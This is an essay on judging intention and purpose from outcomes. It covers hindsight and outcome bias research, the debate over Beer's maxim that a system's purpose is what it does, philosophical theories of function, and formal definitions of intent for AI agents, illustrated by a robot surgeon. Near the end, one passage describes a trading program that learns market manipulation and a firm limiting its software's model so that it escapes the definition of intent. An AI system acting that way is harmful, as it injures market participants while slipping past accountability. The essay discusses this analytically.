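Baruch Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, tested how knowing an outcome affects people's estimates of how likely it was. Students in Israel read short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with a sentence added at the end that presented one of the outcomes as the real one. Each group received a different outcome, so three of the four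 read a false ending.

Readers who did not know the ending gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory, but those who read that the British had won gave them 57.2%. Readers told that the Gurkhas had won gave them 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who did not know the ending. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with four events, and the estimate rose in all 24 comparisons of this kind, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. He called this effect creeping determinism, but psychologists now usually call it hindsight bias.

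Readers' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought had mattered. The passage mentions that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. One set of students rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale if they thought the British had won, and 4.11 if they thought the Gurkhas had. Someone who reads about the pile-up may likewise find that the wind forecast stands out from everything else the gardener might have considered that morning.

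The students were not obviously making a mistake. A British victory is some evidence that the British were stronger than they looked, and nobody can say what the correct probability was for a war that took place once. Fischhoff therefore told another 80 students the endings and asked them to answer as they would have done without knowing them. Their estimates for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points higher than those of people who didn't know. He then asked 94 students to guess how others who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who hadn't. These errors are harder to excuse, because Fischhoff was now asking how likely the outcome would have looked to somebody who didn't know it, rather than how likely it was.

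Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. FORRT lists three, of which two failed, and Seda and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the original experiment replicates poorly. The successful attempt, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the version closest to an observer's task, in which people try to ignore the ending. The disagreement is still a good reason not to rely on Fischhoff's exact figures. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff described the bias as a failure to realise how much observing an event has changed one's view of the world.

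The agent can make the same mistake about himself. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months afterwards, the same people remembered giving the events they believed had happened higher probabilities than they had. So if the gardener says in tears that he always knew the smoke would reach the road, that isn't conclusive evidence that he did, either.

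### Judging a decision by its result

Even an observer who knows how likely the harm was may judge the agent by what happened. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey separated this effect from hindsight bias by telling participants the probabilities. In one of their cases, a painful heart condition has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Participants rated the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

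The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same facts and made the same choice in both cases. Only 20 undergraduates took part, and each judged 15 medical cases, including both versions of this one. Across all the matched pairs, they rated the decision with the good outcome higher 44% of the time and the one with the bad outcome higher 9% of the time. The rest of the time, they rated the two the same, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

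The researchers asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said it should not, and the other was unsure. All seven had still let it count, as had four students who said they had ignored it.

Baron and Hershey also tested simple gambles, because the students might not have believed that a physician would know so little. Nobody could have had inside information about the gambles. A man chooses a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300, and then learns what the gamble would have paid. On a scale from −30 to 30, readers rated his choice 15.1 if he would have won nothing and 9.3 if he would have won the $300, though he received $200 in both cases.

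Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, published their analysis plan in advance and repeated the heart operation experiment with 692 people. Each person saw only one version, as happens in real life, and had to answer a question about the 8% risk correctly before rating the decision. The gap in ratings between success and failure was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, depending on whether the physician or the patient had decided. It was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count.

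Outcomes are sometimes good evidence about a decision. If we know less than the agent did, a disaster is some reason to suspect that he ignored a warning. Baron and Hershey accepted that when we know nothing else, a bad result may be fair grounds for thinking that someone decided badly. But once we know what the agent knew, the result adds no evidence about his decision. If we have the gardener's forecast, his map and the size of his heap of leaves, the crash can't make his decision any worse.

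### Wrongness, blame and punishment

Someone who lets the outcome affect their judgment may be answering a different question from the one we asked. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two men who drive home drunk and skid on the same icy roads. One hits a tree and the other kills a girl. In Massachusetts, the first could expect a $250 fine and the second at least two and a half years in prison. Philosophers call this moral luck. Many people feel that the two men behaved equally badly but would not give them the same sentence.

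Cushman tested this by varying what an agent believed, what she wanted and what happened. In one story, Jenny is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. She either wants to burn his hand or does not, and either thinks the heat will reach it or does not. Then he either burns his hand or happens to let go in time. This makes eight versions of the story. Cushman wrote eight stories, each with eight versions, and gave them to people on a website. One group of 160 people rated how wrong the behaviour was, and other groups of the same size rated how permissible it was, how much blame the agent deserved, or how much punishment she deserved. The table gives the share of the variation in their ratings that each factor explained.

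| Question | What the agent believed | What the agent wanted | Whether the harm happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The percentages depend on the stories, and Cushman might have got different ones with worse injuries. But whether the partner burned his hand clearly made a considerable difference to how much people blamed Jenny and wanted to punish her, and hardly any to how wrong they thought her behaviour was. They even blamed her a little for a burn she neither wanted nor expected.

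Belief mattered more than desire for all four questions. This helps explain why people judge the chairman so harshly, since he believes the harm will happen but does not want it. It also suggests that they would judge the wage-earner at the pump harshly, whatever they said about his intentions.

In a further experiment, the partner lets go of Jenny's piece of metal but then picks up another hot piece and burns himself. If Jenny had been trying to burn him, people blamed her less in this case than when he was not hurt at all, although her attempt was the same. Cushman's explanation is that we judge in two ways at once. We look for whoever caused an injury, and we also ask what was in the mind of the person who acted. We blame Jenny less when we find that somebody else caused the injury, but if nobody is hurt, we have no cause to look for and judge her by her intentions alone.

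Cushman told readers what Jenny wanted and believed. Observers of a real accident usually have to guess what the agent had in mind, and they may base that guess on the outcome. Kupfer and colleagues (2026) call this "backwards inference" in *Mental states*, a review of research on moral judgement. A bad result can therefore affect a judgement in two ways. People blame an agent more for harm he caused, and they also think worse of what he had in mind. The second effect can influence even people who believe that only intentions matter.

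An observer who knows the outcome is therefore biased about both what the agent intended and what he could have foreseen. This is a problem for judges and juries, who have to decide whether a harm was foreseeable but rarely hear cases in which no harm occurred. The observer may still be right, but his claim needs evidence from before the event, such as a memo, a warning, or what the agent did when he had a less harmful way to get what he wanted. In the gardener's case, a critic could show the forecast, the map and a photograph of the heap of leaves to someone who hasn't heard about the crash, and ask what might go wrong.

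## Is a system's purpose what it does? Stafford Beer's maxim

Someone who says a welfare office's real purpose is to humiliate claimants seldom has written proof that anyone intended this. He may instead cite what the office does and Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. If the maxim is true, the office's behavior is enough to establish its purpose.

The maxim comes from Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who had worked as production controller of a steelworks. Beer developed management cybernetics, which applies the study of how animals and machines regulate themselves to companies and governments. He used the phrase in his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise* and in many lectures afterwards. He argued that it is pointless to say that a system's purpose is to do something it constantly fails to do. The idea is useful to a consultant because when he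 points out that a procedure doesn't work, managers respond by repeating what it is for.

Beer also thought that an outsider could learn a lot about an organisation without seeing inside it. In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) repeated a rule from the earlier book that one need not enter a black box to understand its function. A black box is anything whose inner workings the observer can't inspect. For example, anyone can find out what a vending machine does by putting in coins and pressing buttons. In *What is cybernetics?*, an address at the University of Valladolid, Beer (2002) called the maxim a "bald fact" and a better starting point than assumptions about good intentions.

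The examples in the 1979 book were less blunt. A car company moved spare parts between its repair shops so slowly that something else on Beer's car would break before the first part arrived. He guessed that for the company this was a way to keep less money tied up in stock, but for him it was a system for not supplying spare parts. His home in Wales was forty miles from a mainline station, and the small train he had to catch was full of noisy tourists and had no smoking carriage. He concluded that the purpose of the railway network was to discourage him from travelling by rail.

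Beer knew that this was absurd, and used it to show that observers impute purposes to systems. According to Quality Digest, he wrote that a good observer will impute a system's purpose from its actions. In 1989 he added that the purposes observers impute are probably idiosyncratic. The biggest confusion of his career was over the purpose of a health system, for which he found as many answers as there were interests involved.

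This makes the maxim a weaker claim than it sounds. It is a fact that the parts arrive late, but when Beer calls lateness the system's purpose, he is choosing one of the many things the system does. The company's accountant would choose another, and neither choice shows what anyone at the company wants.

Some of Beer's followers have been less modest. In *Approach*, the introduction to a blog about the maxim, Veryard quotes Bill Livingstone, who shortened the maxim to POSIWID after hearing Beer speak in 1986. Livingstone wrote that what a system does is by definition its purpose, and that he had never encountered a counterexample, but his definition makes counterexamples impossible.

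### Describing and accusing

On the descriptive reading, the maxim is advice to study what a system does and set its stated aims aside. An engineer tracing a fault checks whether a program writes its messages to the log, whatever the manual says. A safety inspector counts a factory's injuries before she reads its safety policy. This is good advice, and people can follow it without claiming to know what anybody wants.

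On the accusing reading, whoever runs a system that keeps doing harm must want the harm. Dash (2024) comes close to this in *Systems*, where his rule is that "the machine is never broken". He writes that when American jails hold innocent people in terrible conditions because they can't afford bail, the system is working correctly and doing what it is designed to do. He introduces the rule as a useful starting assumption, but a few paragraphs later he calls it an obvious truth.

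A steady outcome does show that the system produces it, not individual mistakes. If poor defendants go to jail year after year under a rule that they must pay or stay, a few careless clerks aren't to blame, and better clerks wouldn't help. A reader quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025), by the blogger Scott Alexander, said that we can rely on such a system to produce its outcome "just as if it were designed to do so".

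But "just as if" leaves open whether anybody designed it to do so. The legislators may have wanted poor people in jail, or they may only have wanted defendants to turn up for trial and not cared much about those who couldn't pay. In the second case the detentions are a foreseen side effect. The legislators still have to answer for them, so a critic can hold them accountable without the accusing reading.

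### The dispute of 2025

In April 2025 Alexander argued that the maxim is obviously false. If it were true, he wrote, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, the purpose of the Ukrainian army would be to get stuck in a years-long stalemate with Russia, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital tries to cure as many patients as it can, but cancer is hard to cure. The Ukrainian army tries to win, but the Russian army is fighting to stop it. The buses carry people around New York, and the carbon dioxide is a side effect. So people who apply the maxim literally will mistake failures and side effects for purposes.

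Many readers defended the maxim, including Charles Lehman, who returned to Beer's original point about constant failure. Alexander replied with the example of Iran's intelligence agency, which constantly fails to stop Israel from infiltrating the country's nuclear programme. Anyone who knows that stopping infiltration is the agency's purpose can predict that it will question security staff and try to intercept Israeli messages. Without using that knowledge, they couldn't rule out even an unrelated activity such as its officers taking up ballet.

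This is a good answer to Beer, and some early work in his own field supports it. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", one of the founding papers of cybernetics. They counted a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful in itself but not a clock, because the torpedo steers towards a final condition and the clock only runs. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a draughty house may never get the room that warm, but the boiler comes on when the temperature falls and stays on longer if somebody opens a window. An observer who only read the thermometer would conclude that the system was for keeping the room chilly, but could discover the mistake by opening the window and watching how the boiler responded.

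Another reader suggested that when the people in charge know about a side effect and carry on, the side effect is as much the system's purpose as the benefit is. Alexander replied with an imaginary New York department that exists to emit as much carbon dioxide as possible. People sometimes ride motorcycles along its vast network of pipes to get across town. The department and the city's buses both emit carbon dioxide and help people travel, but they are plainly different kinds of organisation. If we call every known effect a purpose, we lose the easiest way to say how they differ.

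A reader called Rob defended the maxim with a joke about a man whose outdoor cats keep getting eaten by coyotes. Each time, the man gets a new cat from the shelter. His neighbour tells him it sounds as if he is just feeding shelter cats to coyotes. The man is to blame for the dead cats, because by the third one he knows what will happen and ought to stop. But feeding coyotes was never his purpose, since he would be delighted if they moved away.

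Joost de Wit argued that the hospital is designed to cure 66% of its patients, because its money, doctors and drugs are limited. Alexander imagined that the cure rate was on course to reach 70% next year, and that someone proposed bringing it back to 66% by getting a doctor to start drinking again. The hospital would sack whoever suggested this, but it would eventually accept a cheap and easy way to cure more people. So "cure as many as possible" predicts what the hospital will do, unlike "cure 66%".

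Aashish Reddy gave the most careful defence in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does* (2025). He conceded that the maxim fails for the hospital and the army, whose disappointing results come from hard problems, but thought it works when results come from how an organisation rewards and penalises its own people. A civil service that rewards caution will be slow, however sincerely its leaders talk about innovation, and it could get different results by changing its incentives.

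Alexander had answered an earlier version of this by saying that "purpose" is a synonym for "goal", and that the civil service has the goal of rapid change but perverse incentives give it the opposite effect. Reddy replied that goals belong to individuals, who have minds, while purposes belong to systems. A founder, the present director and the staff may all want different things, and an average of their goals may be something none of them wants. He added that a bird's wing has a purpose, although nobody designed it and so nobody had a goal for it.

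Reddy is right that a purpose need not be anybody's goal, but watching what a wing does isn't enough to tell us what it is for. Wings enable flight, but they also cast shadows, shed feathers and harbour lice. We single out flight because it helps to explain why birds have wings. Reddy partly accepts this, since he says we should look for whatever justifies a system's continued existence. Philosophers had been working on that idea since the 1970s.

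### What hearts and buses are for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. It does both at every beat, so we can't tell which is its function from how often it does each. In "Functions" (1973), the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they thump, so pumping is the heart's function. Wright's formula also excludes lucky accidents. If a loose nut falls under a badly set valve screw in an engine and corrects the setting, the engine runs better, but the nut isn't there because it adjusts valves.

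Christopher Boorse found a counterexample to Wright's formula in 1976. A hose carrying chlorine gas springs a leak, and the gas knocks out the scientist who was about to mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there. The formula therefore implies that releasing gas is the leak's function, which is absurd. Similarly, an office may keep its records so badly that no auditor can find the evidence that would get the filing system replaced. The bad filing then lasts because it hides that evidence, though perhaps nobody planned it and everybody hates it.

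Ruth Millikan's account excludes the leak by requiring a history of copying. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she held, roughly, that a thing's function is an effect its ancestors had that helps explain why they were copied. Your heart descends from hearts that kept their owners alive by pumping, whereas the leak has no such ancestors. The account also allows for failure, since a diseased heart that can't pump is still for pumping. Millikan pointed out that sperm are for fertilising eggs although nearly all of them die without doing so, a claim Beer would have had to call pointless.

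Robert Cummins thought that why a thing exists is a separate question from what its function is. In "Functional Analysis" (1975), he defined a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of a larger system that the analyst wants to explain. The heart's function is to pump if we want to explain how the body carries oxygen, but to produce the throb if we want to explain the circulatory system's rhythmic noise. Cummins accepted this but thought the second analysis hardly worth giving, because the noise is no harder to understand than the parts that make it. He found a functional analysis interesting when it explains a sophisticated capacity through simple parts put together in a complicated way.

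On Wright's account, New York's buses are for transport. The city runs them because they carry passengers, and it would not keep them for their exhaust. Millikan would add that the city orders new buses because the old ones carried passengers. On Cummins's account, the buses' function depends on what the person asking wants to explain. An economist studying how people get to work will say that it is to carry passengers. A climate scientist studying how the city comes to emit so much carbon dioxide may say that it is to emit the gas. She isn't explaining why New York has buses, so an observer who quotes her as proof of the bus company's real aim has misunderstood her.

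Wright's account can also support the observer. Suppose that a route carries three passengers a day, and the council keeps it because the depot employs many of the council leader's voters. Then winning votes is a function of the route, whatever the timetable says. This could be true even if nobody on the council had noticed, provided that councillors who closed depots kept losing their seats. (Robert Merton called unnoticed benefits of this kind latent functions.)

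But selection is easy to misuse. *POSIWID*, an essay in the newsletter Squishy Computer, says the purpose of any evolved system is its own survival and propagation, so wheat is for making more wheat and the grain we eat is a by-product. But farmers have sown wheat for thousands of years because they could eat the grain, and they kept seed from the plants that suited them. On Wright's account, that makes feeding people one of wheat's purposes. Survival is also too general an answer to be much use, because it applies equally to wheat, wasps and any bus company that has had to compete, and doesn't explain what any of them does to survive.

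### The frog and the pellets

A frog sits still until something small and dark moves past, then flicks out its tongue. "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" (Jerome Lettvin and colleagues, 1959) describes nerve fibres from the frog's eye to its brain that respond to such objects. It also notes that a frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move. In a pond, small dark moving things are often flies, but the frog also snaps at a lead pellet if an experimenter rolls one past.

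A frog that snaps at a pellet might be trying to catch dark specks, flies or food. Someone who has read about evolution may say that it is really trying to spread its genes. The answer affects whether the frog has made a mistake, because the pellet is a dark speck but not a fly.

Wright and Millikan explained the heart's purpose by its ancestry. Jerry Fodor argued that ancestry can't settle which description of the frog's target is right, because the things ancestral frogs caught were dark specks, flies and food all at once. Catching them helped the frogs leave offspring, so natural selection favours frogs that eat flies, whether they eat them as flies or as specks.

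Elliott Sober had described a toy that helps with part of this problem. A child shakes a tube so that coloured balls fall through a series of sieves. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and all the smallest balls are green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, since a large green ball would stay at the top. Sober's distinction lets us ignore any feature of flies that made no difference to the frogs. But it doesn't rule out either description, because the specks' darkness and food value both made a difference. The frogs' eyes responded to darkness, and frogs that filled up on grit would have starved.

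These descriptions of the frog's behavior form a series like Anscombe's descriptions of the man at the pump. The frog spreads its genes by feeding, it feeds by catching flies, and it catches flies by snapping at dark specks. We could learn how far along the series the man's intention went by asking him, which we can't do with a frog.

Karen Neander's answer was to ask what the frog's visual system is most directly responsible for. The eye and brain help to feed the frog by picking out small, dark, moving things. Whether those things are nourishing depends on what lives in the pond. A vet would find nothing wrong with the eyes of a frog that snapped at a pellet, but would suspect damage if it snapped at large, white, motionless stones. Neander concluded that the frog's visual system represents something small, dark and moving, so it has made no mistake about the pellet.

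Millikan looked instead at the parts of the frog that use the signal. When the signal arrives, the tongue shoots out and the stomach gets ready to digest. This helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so the signal means food, and signaling at the pellet is a mistake. This holds even if mistakes are common. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for safety. Most of these alarms may be false, but the slap still means danger, because diving is useful only when there is danger.

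Both answers are reasonable, and neither implies that the frog is trying to spread its genes. A neuroscientist who wants to know how the frog tells one object from another will prefer Neander's. A zookeeper whose frog has swallowed lead will probably prefer Millikan's, which implies that something has gone wrong. Selection history rules out many other answers, such as that the frog is after the sound of the fly's wings. But the choice between specks and food seems to depend partly on what we want to explain, as Cummins would have expected.

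### What selection favours and what the agent wants

Evolution did favour frogs that spread their genes, so it is an understandable mistake to say that this is what a frog is really doing. The mistake confuses two things that the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes: an agent's design objectives, meaning whatever designers or a selection process made it good at, and the goals that the agent itself wants to achieve. Evolution gave insects instincts that let them contribute to elaborate societies without needing to understand them. Ngo is mainly concerned with artificial agents. A program could play the stock market very well, and so accumulate power as its makers intended, without having power as a goal or understanding how its trades affect society.

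An agent can also have goals that it was not selected to have. Ngo notes that some people want to influence the world centuries from now, although evolution never favoured people for caring about such distant events. People who use contraception act directly against what evolution favoured, and usually know it.

Ngo suggests judging whether an agent has goals of its own by looking at several abilities, each of which comes in degrees. These include considering different plans, choosing between them by their outcomes, and adapting a plan when circumstances change. A frog that snaps at one pellet after another is bad at adapting. If the pond held nothing but pellets, it might keep snapping until it starved. Computer scientists have tried to measure goal-directedness from behaviour alone.

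The same distinction applies to people at work. Investors may keep only the managers who raise the share price. After twenty years of this, an observer could fairly say that the company selects for a high share price, but he couldn't infer that the woman who runs its railway division thinks about the share price when she orders new trains. She may order them because she likes trains, and have kept her job because good trains happen to be profitable.

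### Would they carry on without it?

To judge whether an outcome is a system's purpose, an observer can ask whether it recurs, and whether people would change or abandon the activity if it stopped. The gardener's pile-up fails the first test, because it happened once in many years of bonfires. The hospital's deaths and the buses' carbon dioxide recur, but they fail the second. If patients stopped dying, the hospital's staff would be glad and carry on, and if the exhaust became clean, the buses would run as before. Carrying passengers passes both tests, because if the buses stopped doing it, the city would try to find out why and eventually sell them.

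In the 2025 dispute, Leah Libresco Sargeant drew a similar test from the doctrine of double effect. She asked whether a system would happily do the good without the bad if it could. She thought the cancer hospital would, but the system of environmental review that the National Environmental Policy Act requires for American federal projects would not. She didn't argue for the second answer. To support it, she would have to show that somebody with influence over the reviews values the delay or expense they cause.

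Alexander found the test interesting but saw a difficulty. A charity might help the poor and also pay its chief executive a high salary. The board, the donors and the junior staff would agree to stop paying him if the charity could help the poor just as much without doing so, but he would not. There is no single answer to what "the charity" would do. The observer can still say who would do what, and who has the power to get their way. If the chief executive could block any plan that cut his pay, his pay is part of what keeps the charity as it is.

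Asking about particular people also shows where there is no hidden purpose. In Alexander's account of San Francisco, some groups build shelters for homeless people, while others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Both mostly do what they claim, and the conflict between them prolongs homelessness. Perhaps nobody in these groups wants to keep people on the streets, but someone who treats the groups as one system will say that this is its purpose.

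Other readers cited Pournelle's Iron Law, which they took to mean that an organisation set up to solve a problem soon acquires an interest in prolonging it, since its staff would otherwise lose their jobs. Alexander asked whether there would be fewer fires if we abolished the fire department. That doesn't rule out such an interest, because a fire department can put out nearly every fire in town and still campaign against sprinklers that would make half its crews redundant. We could check whether a department puts its jobs ahead of preventing fires by looking at how it responded when somebody proposed sprinklers.

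Observers can seldom stop an outcome to see what happens, but sometimes it stops or nearly stops without them. Suppose a county stops jailing defendants who can't afford bail, and they turn up for trial as often as before. If the officials who used to defend bail lose interest in it, they probably did want it only to get people to court. If they look for another way to keep the same people in jail, Dash has some evidence that jailing them was the purpose.

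## Computing what an agent intends: the robot surgeon

Computer scientists have turned the test for what the bail officials wanted into a calculation, because they want to determine what a program intends and can't count on it to answer Anscombe's "Why?" truthfully.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) base their definitions of intention on the same idea. An agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. In one of Ward's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He wouldn't light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, so he intends to get the money. But he doesn't intend to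 destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if a falling tree were going to crush it anyway.

To do the calculation, we need the agent's causal model, the probabilities it gives to different results, and its utilities, which are numbers for how good it considers each result. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Both definitions assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

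### What the surgeon intends

A robot surgeon removes brain tumours. Every patient will die without the operation, but some die despite it. Ward and colleagues took this case from Hal Ashton's work on definitions of intent for algorithms. They used it to show that an agent can intend to affect whether a patient lives without intending the death that follows.

Suppose operating saves 70 of every 100 patients, and the robot values survival at 1 and death at 0. Operating then has an expected utility of 0.7 and withholding surgery has an expected utility of 0, so the robot operates. To find out why, we imagine that it withholds surgery but some of the results of operating happen anyway.

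| Results carried over to withholding | Utility of operating | Utility of withholding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0 |
| Survival of the 70 patients whom operating would save | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Death of the 30 patients whom operating would not save | 0.7 | 0 |

If the 70 patients were going to live anyway, withholding surgery would be as good as operating, so the robot intends their survival. Assuming that the 30 patients would also die if the robot withheld surgery doesn't make withholding any better, because they would die without surgery anyway, so the robot doesn't intend their deaths.

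The odds of success don't affect this result. If operating saved only 5 patients in 100, carrying their survival over to withholding would raise its value to 0.05, the same as that of operating. Ashton thought a legal definition should work this way, because otherwise people could go unpunished for attempting crimes that were unlikely to succeed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found it strange to say that a doctor "intends" to cure a patient whose chance of complete remission is only 30%, and preferred "hopes". But the doctor still operates in order to cure the patient, and both definitions are meant to identify his reason for acting.

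### The two definitions in symbols

Write EU(a) for the expected utility of an action a. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start with the variables that the agent wants to influence. An agent who does a intends to affect a variable O if O belongs to a set of variables S such that, for some alternative b,

EU(a) ≤ EU(b, with S as it would be under a)

and no smaller part of S would be enough. In words, once the variables in S have the values that a would give them, the agent has no further reason to prefer a. The agent then intends to bring about a particular value of O if that value is possible and no other possible value is better. For the robot, O is the patient's fate, and survival is the better of its two values.

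Ward and colleagues compare policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. They also use settings, where a setting is one complete way that chance might turn out. An agent with policy π intentionally causes the value of O in a setting if O belongs to a set S, and the setting belongs to a set W, such that, for some alternative policy ρ,

EU(π) ≤ EU(ρ, with S as it would be under π in the settings W)

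and neither S nor W could be smaller. (Strictly, each variable in S has its own W.) For the robot, W consists of the settings in which operating would save the patient. The other settings drop out because fixing a death in them adds nothing, so there is no need to ask which result is best.

This difference matters when the best result depends on luck. Ward and colleagues imagine a program that recommends videos and gains utility when people watch them. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the program but not one it can bring about. They argue that, by the 2018 definition, the program intends the watching that happens when a user falls asleep, but not the ordinary watching that its recommendations produce. Their own definition reverses this, because a sleeping user would have fallen asleep whatever the program recommended.

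Both definitions use sets of variables because agents can have several reasons. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis gains 50 units of utility if his cousin Rufus dies and 50 if Sibella dies, so he plants a bomb where they are having lunch. If we secure only Rufus's death, doing nothing is worth 50 and the bomb is still worth 100. The same holds for Sibella's death, so if we tested the deaths one at a time, we would conclude that Louis intends neither. When we secure both, doing nothing is also worth 100, so he intends both. If he gained only from Rufus's death, securing that death alone would make doing nothing as good as the bomb, so he would not intend Sibella's.

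### An effect the surgeon knows nothing about

While the robot is operating, its motors overload a worn fuse at a substation, and a lift across town stops with a plumber inside. The robot's causal model includes its decision and what happens to the patient, but nothing about lifts. To test whether the robot intended to trap the plumber, we would have to carry the stopped lift over to the case where it withholds surgery. But we can carry over only variables in the robot's own model, so trapping the plumber can never count as intended.

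Adding the lift to the model would not by itself change this. If the robot believes it cannot affect whether the lift stops, holding the lift's state fixed makes no difference to any comparison, so the rule that S must be as small as possible excludes it. Ward and colleagues proved that an agent never intends an outcome it believes it cannot influence. If the robot knows that its motors will stop the lift but gives this no weight, the stopped lift is a foreseen side effect. An agent can intend an outcome only if, in its own model, its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects something it values.

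The gardener's pile-up fails this test because the gardener never thought of it. A case the philosopher Roderick Chisholm invented in 1966 also fails. A man driving to his uncle's house to murder him gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The driver wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but in his model the pedestrian and the uncle were different people. He did not intend to kill either of them by running the pedestrian over.

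Yet by these definitions, an agent that models very little also intends very little. Suppose a trading program has learned by trial and error to place large orders and cancel them, which moves the price and makes money. If its model has no variable for how the price responds, the program doesn't intend to manipulate the market. A firm could therefore keep its software from meeting the definition of intent by limiting what the software models.

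### Compared with what?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the observer choose which alternatives to compare with the action, and that choice can change the conclusion about what the agent intended. In one of their examples, a man can save George, save both Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, or do nothing. Each life is worth 10 to him, the shoes are worth 10.5, and the trouble of any rescue subtracts 1. Saving George is therefore worth 9 and saving the other two is worth 8.5, so he saves George.

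If we compare saving George only with doing nothing, the man intends only to save George. But if we compare it with saving Tom and Jim, and imagine that his shoes would stay clean anyway, saving Tom and Jim is worth 19, so he also intends to protect his shoes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner wanted this result, and suggested that the alternatives include whatever society regards as the moral choice. A moral judgement then helps to determine what the man intends, which is roughly what Knobe thought happens when people judge the chairman.

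The surgeon's intentions can change in the same way. If radiotherapy would save the same 70 patients but take six weeks longer, then the robot operates rather than using radiotherapy only to save time. This is reasonable, since "Why did you operate?" may mean "rather than do nothing" or "rather than use radiotherapy". But an observer who reports only that the robot "intended to save time" omits the comparison with radiotherapy and makes the robot sound callous.

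Which outcomes count as intended also depends on the variables the modeler chooses. Suppose that a student's good grades will get her a job. The grades and the job are worth 10 each to her, and the effort of studying subtracts 1, so studying is worth 19. If she were guaranteed the job but not the grades, not studying would be worth only 10. If she were guaranteed the grades, she would get the job as well, and not studying would be worth 20. The smallest sufficient set therefore contains only the grades, and by the 2018 definition she doesn't intend to get the job, although it is half the reason she studies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a separate variable for her sense of accomplishment.

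### Crushing a skull without meaning to kill

Defenders of double effect must explain how close a harm has to be to an agent's means before he intends the harm as well. Philosophers call this the closeness problem. Suppose a baby's head is stuck during labour, and the mother will die unless the doctor crushes the baby's skull. It sounds absurd to say that he intends only to crush the skull and not to kill the baby, even though he just needs the head to be narrower and would be delighted if the baby somehow lived. Philippa Foot raised the problem in 1967 with the case of cave explorers who use dynamite on a fat man stuck in the cave's mouth, then say they wanted only to blow him to pieces.

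If we give the crushed skull and the death separate variables, the formal definitions support the doctor. If the skull were guaranteed to be crushed whatever he did, the mother would be saved without his acting, so he intends to crush it. If only the death were guaranteed, the head would still be stuck and the mother would still be dying, so he doesn't intend the death. If we use a single variable for crushing and killing, he intends both.

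Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same thing in the case of the man whose body stops a runaway train. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and killing him, whoever diverts the train intends only to hit him, but if a single variable covers both, they intend his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a single variable if the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. But then a killer who can imagine his victim miraculously surviving would intend less than one who can't, even if they do exactly the same thing.

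The law offers another solution, which is to treat almost certain side effects as indirectly intended. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it does not need the passengers to die, but he indirectly intends their deaths because they are almost certain. Ashton included this kind of intention, which is close to Bentham's oblique intention, in his list of requirements for a definition. It gives a sensible verdict on the plane bomber, but it would also condemn a pilot who bombs a military target near civilians, whom double effect was supposed to distinguish from a pilot who aims at them. Ward's definition covers only direct intention, so it distinguishes the two pilots but implies that the plane bomber didn't intend to kill anyone.

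### Blame without intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness separately. For a bad outcome, they ask how much more likely the agent's action made it than an alternative would have done:

δ = max(0, probability of the outcome under a − its probability under b)

They then reduce the blame if the alternative would have cost the agent more. If c is an action's cost to the agent, the blameworthiness of a relative to b is

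δ × (N − max(0, c(b) − c(a))) / N

where N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less cost counts as an excuse. The agent's blameworthiness is the highest figure we get from any alternative.

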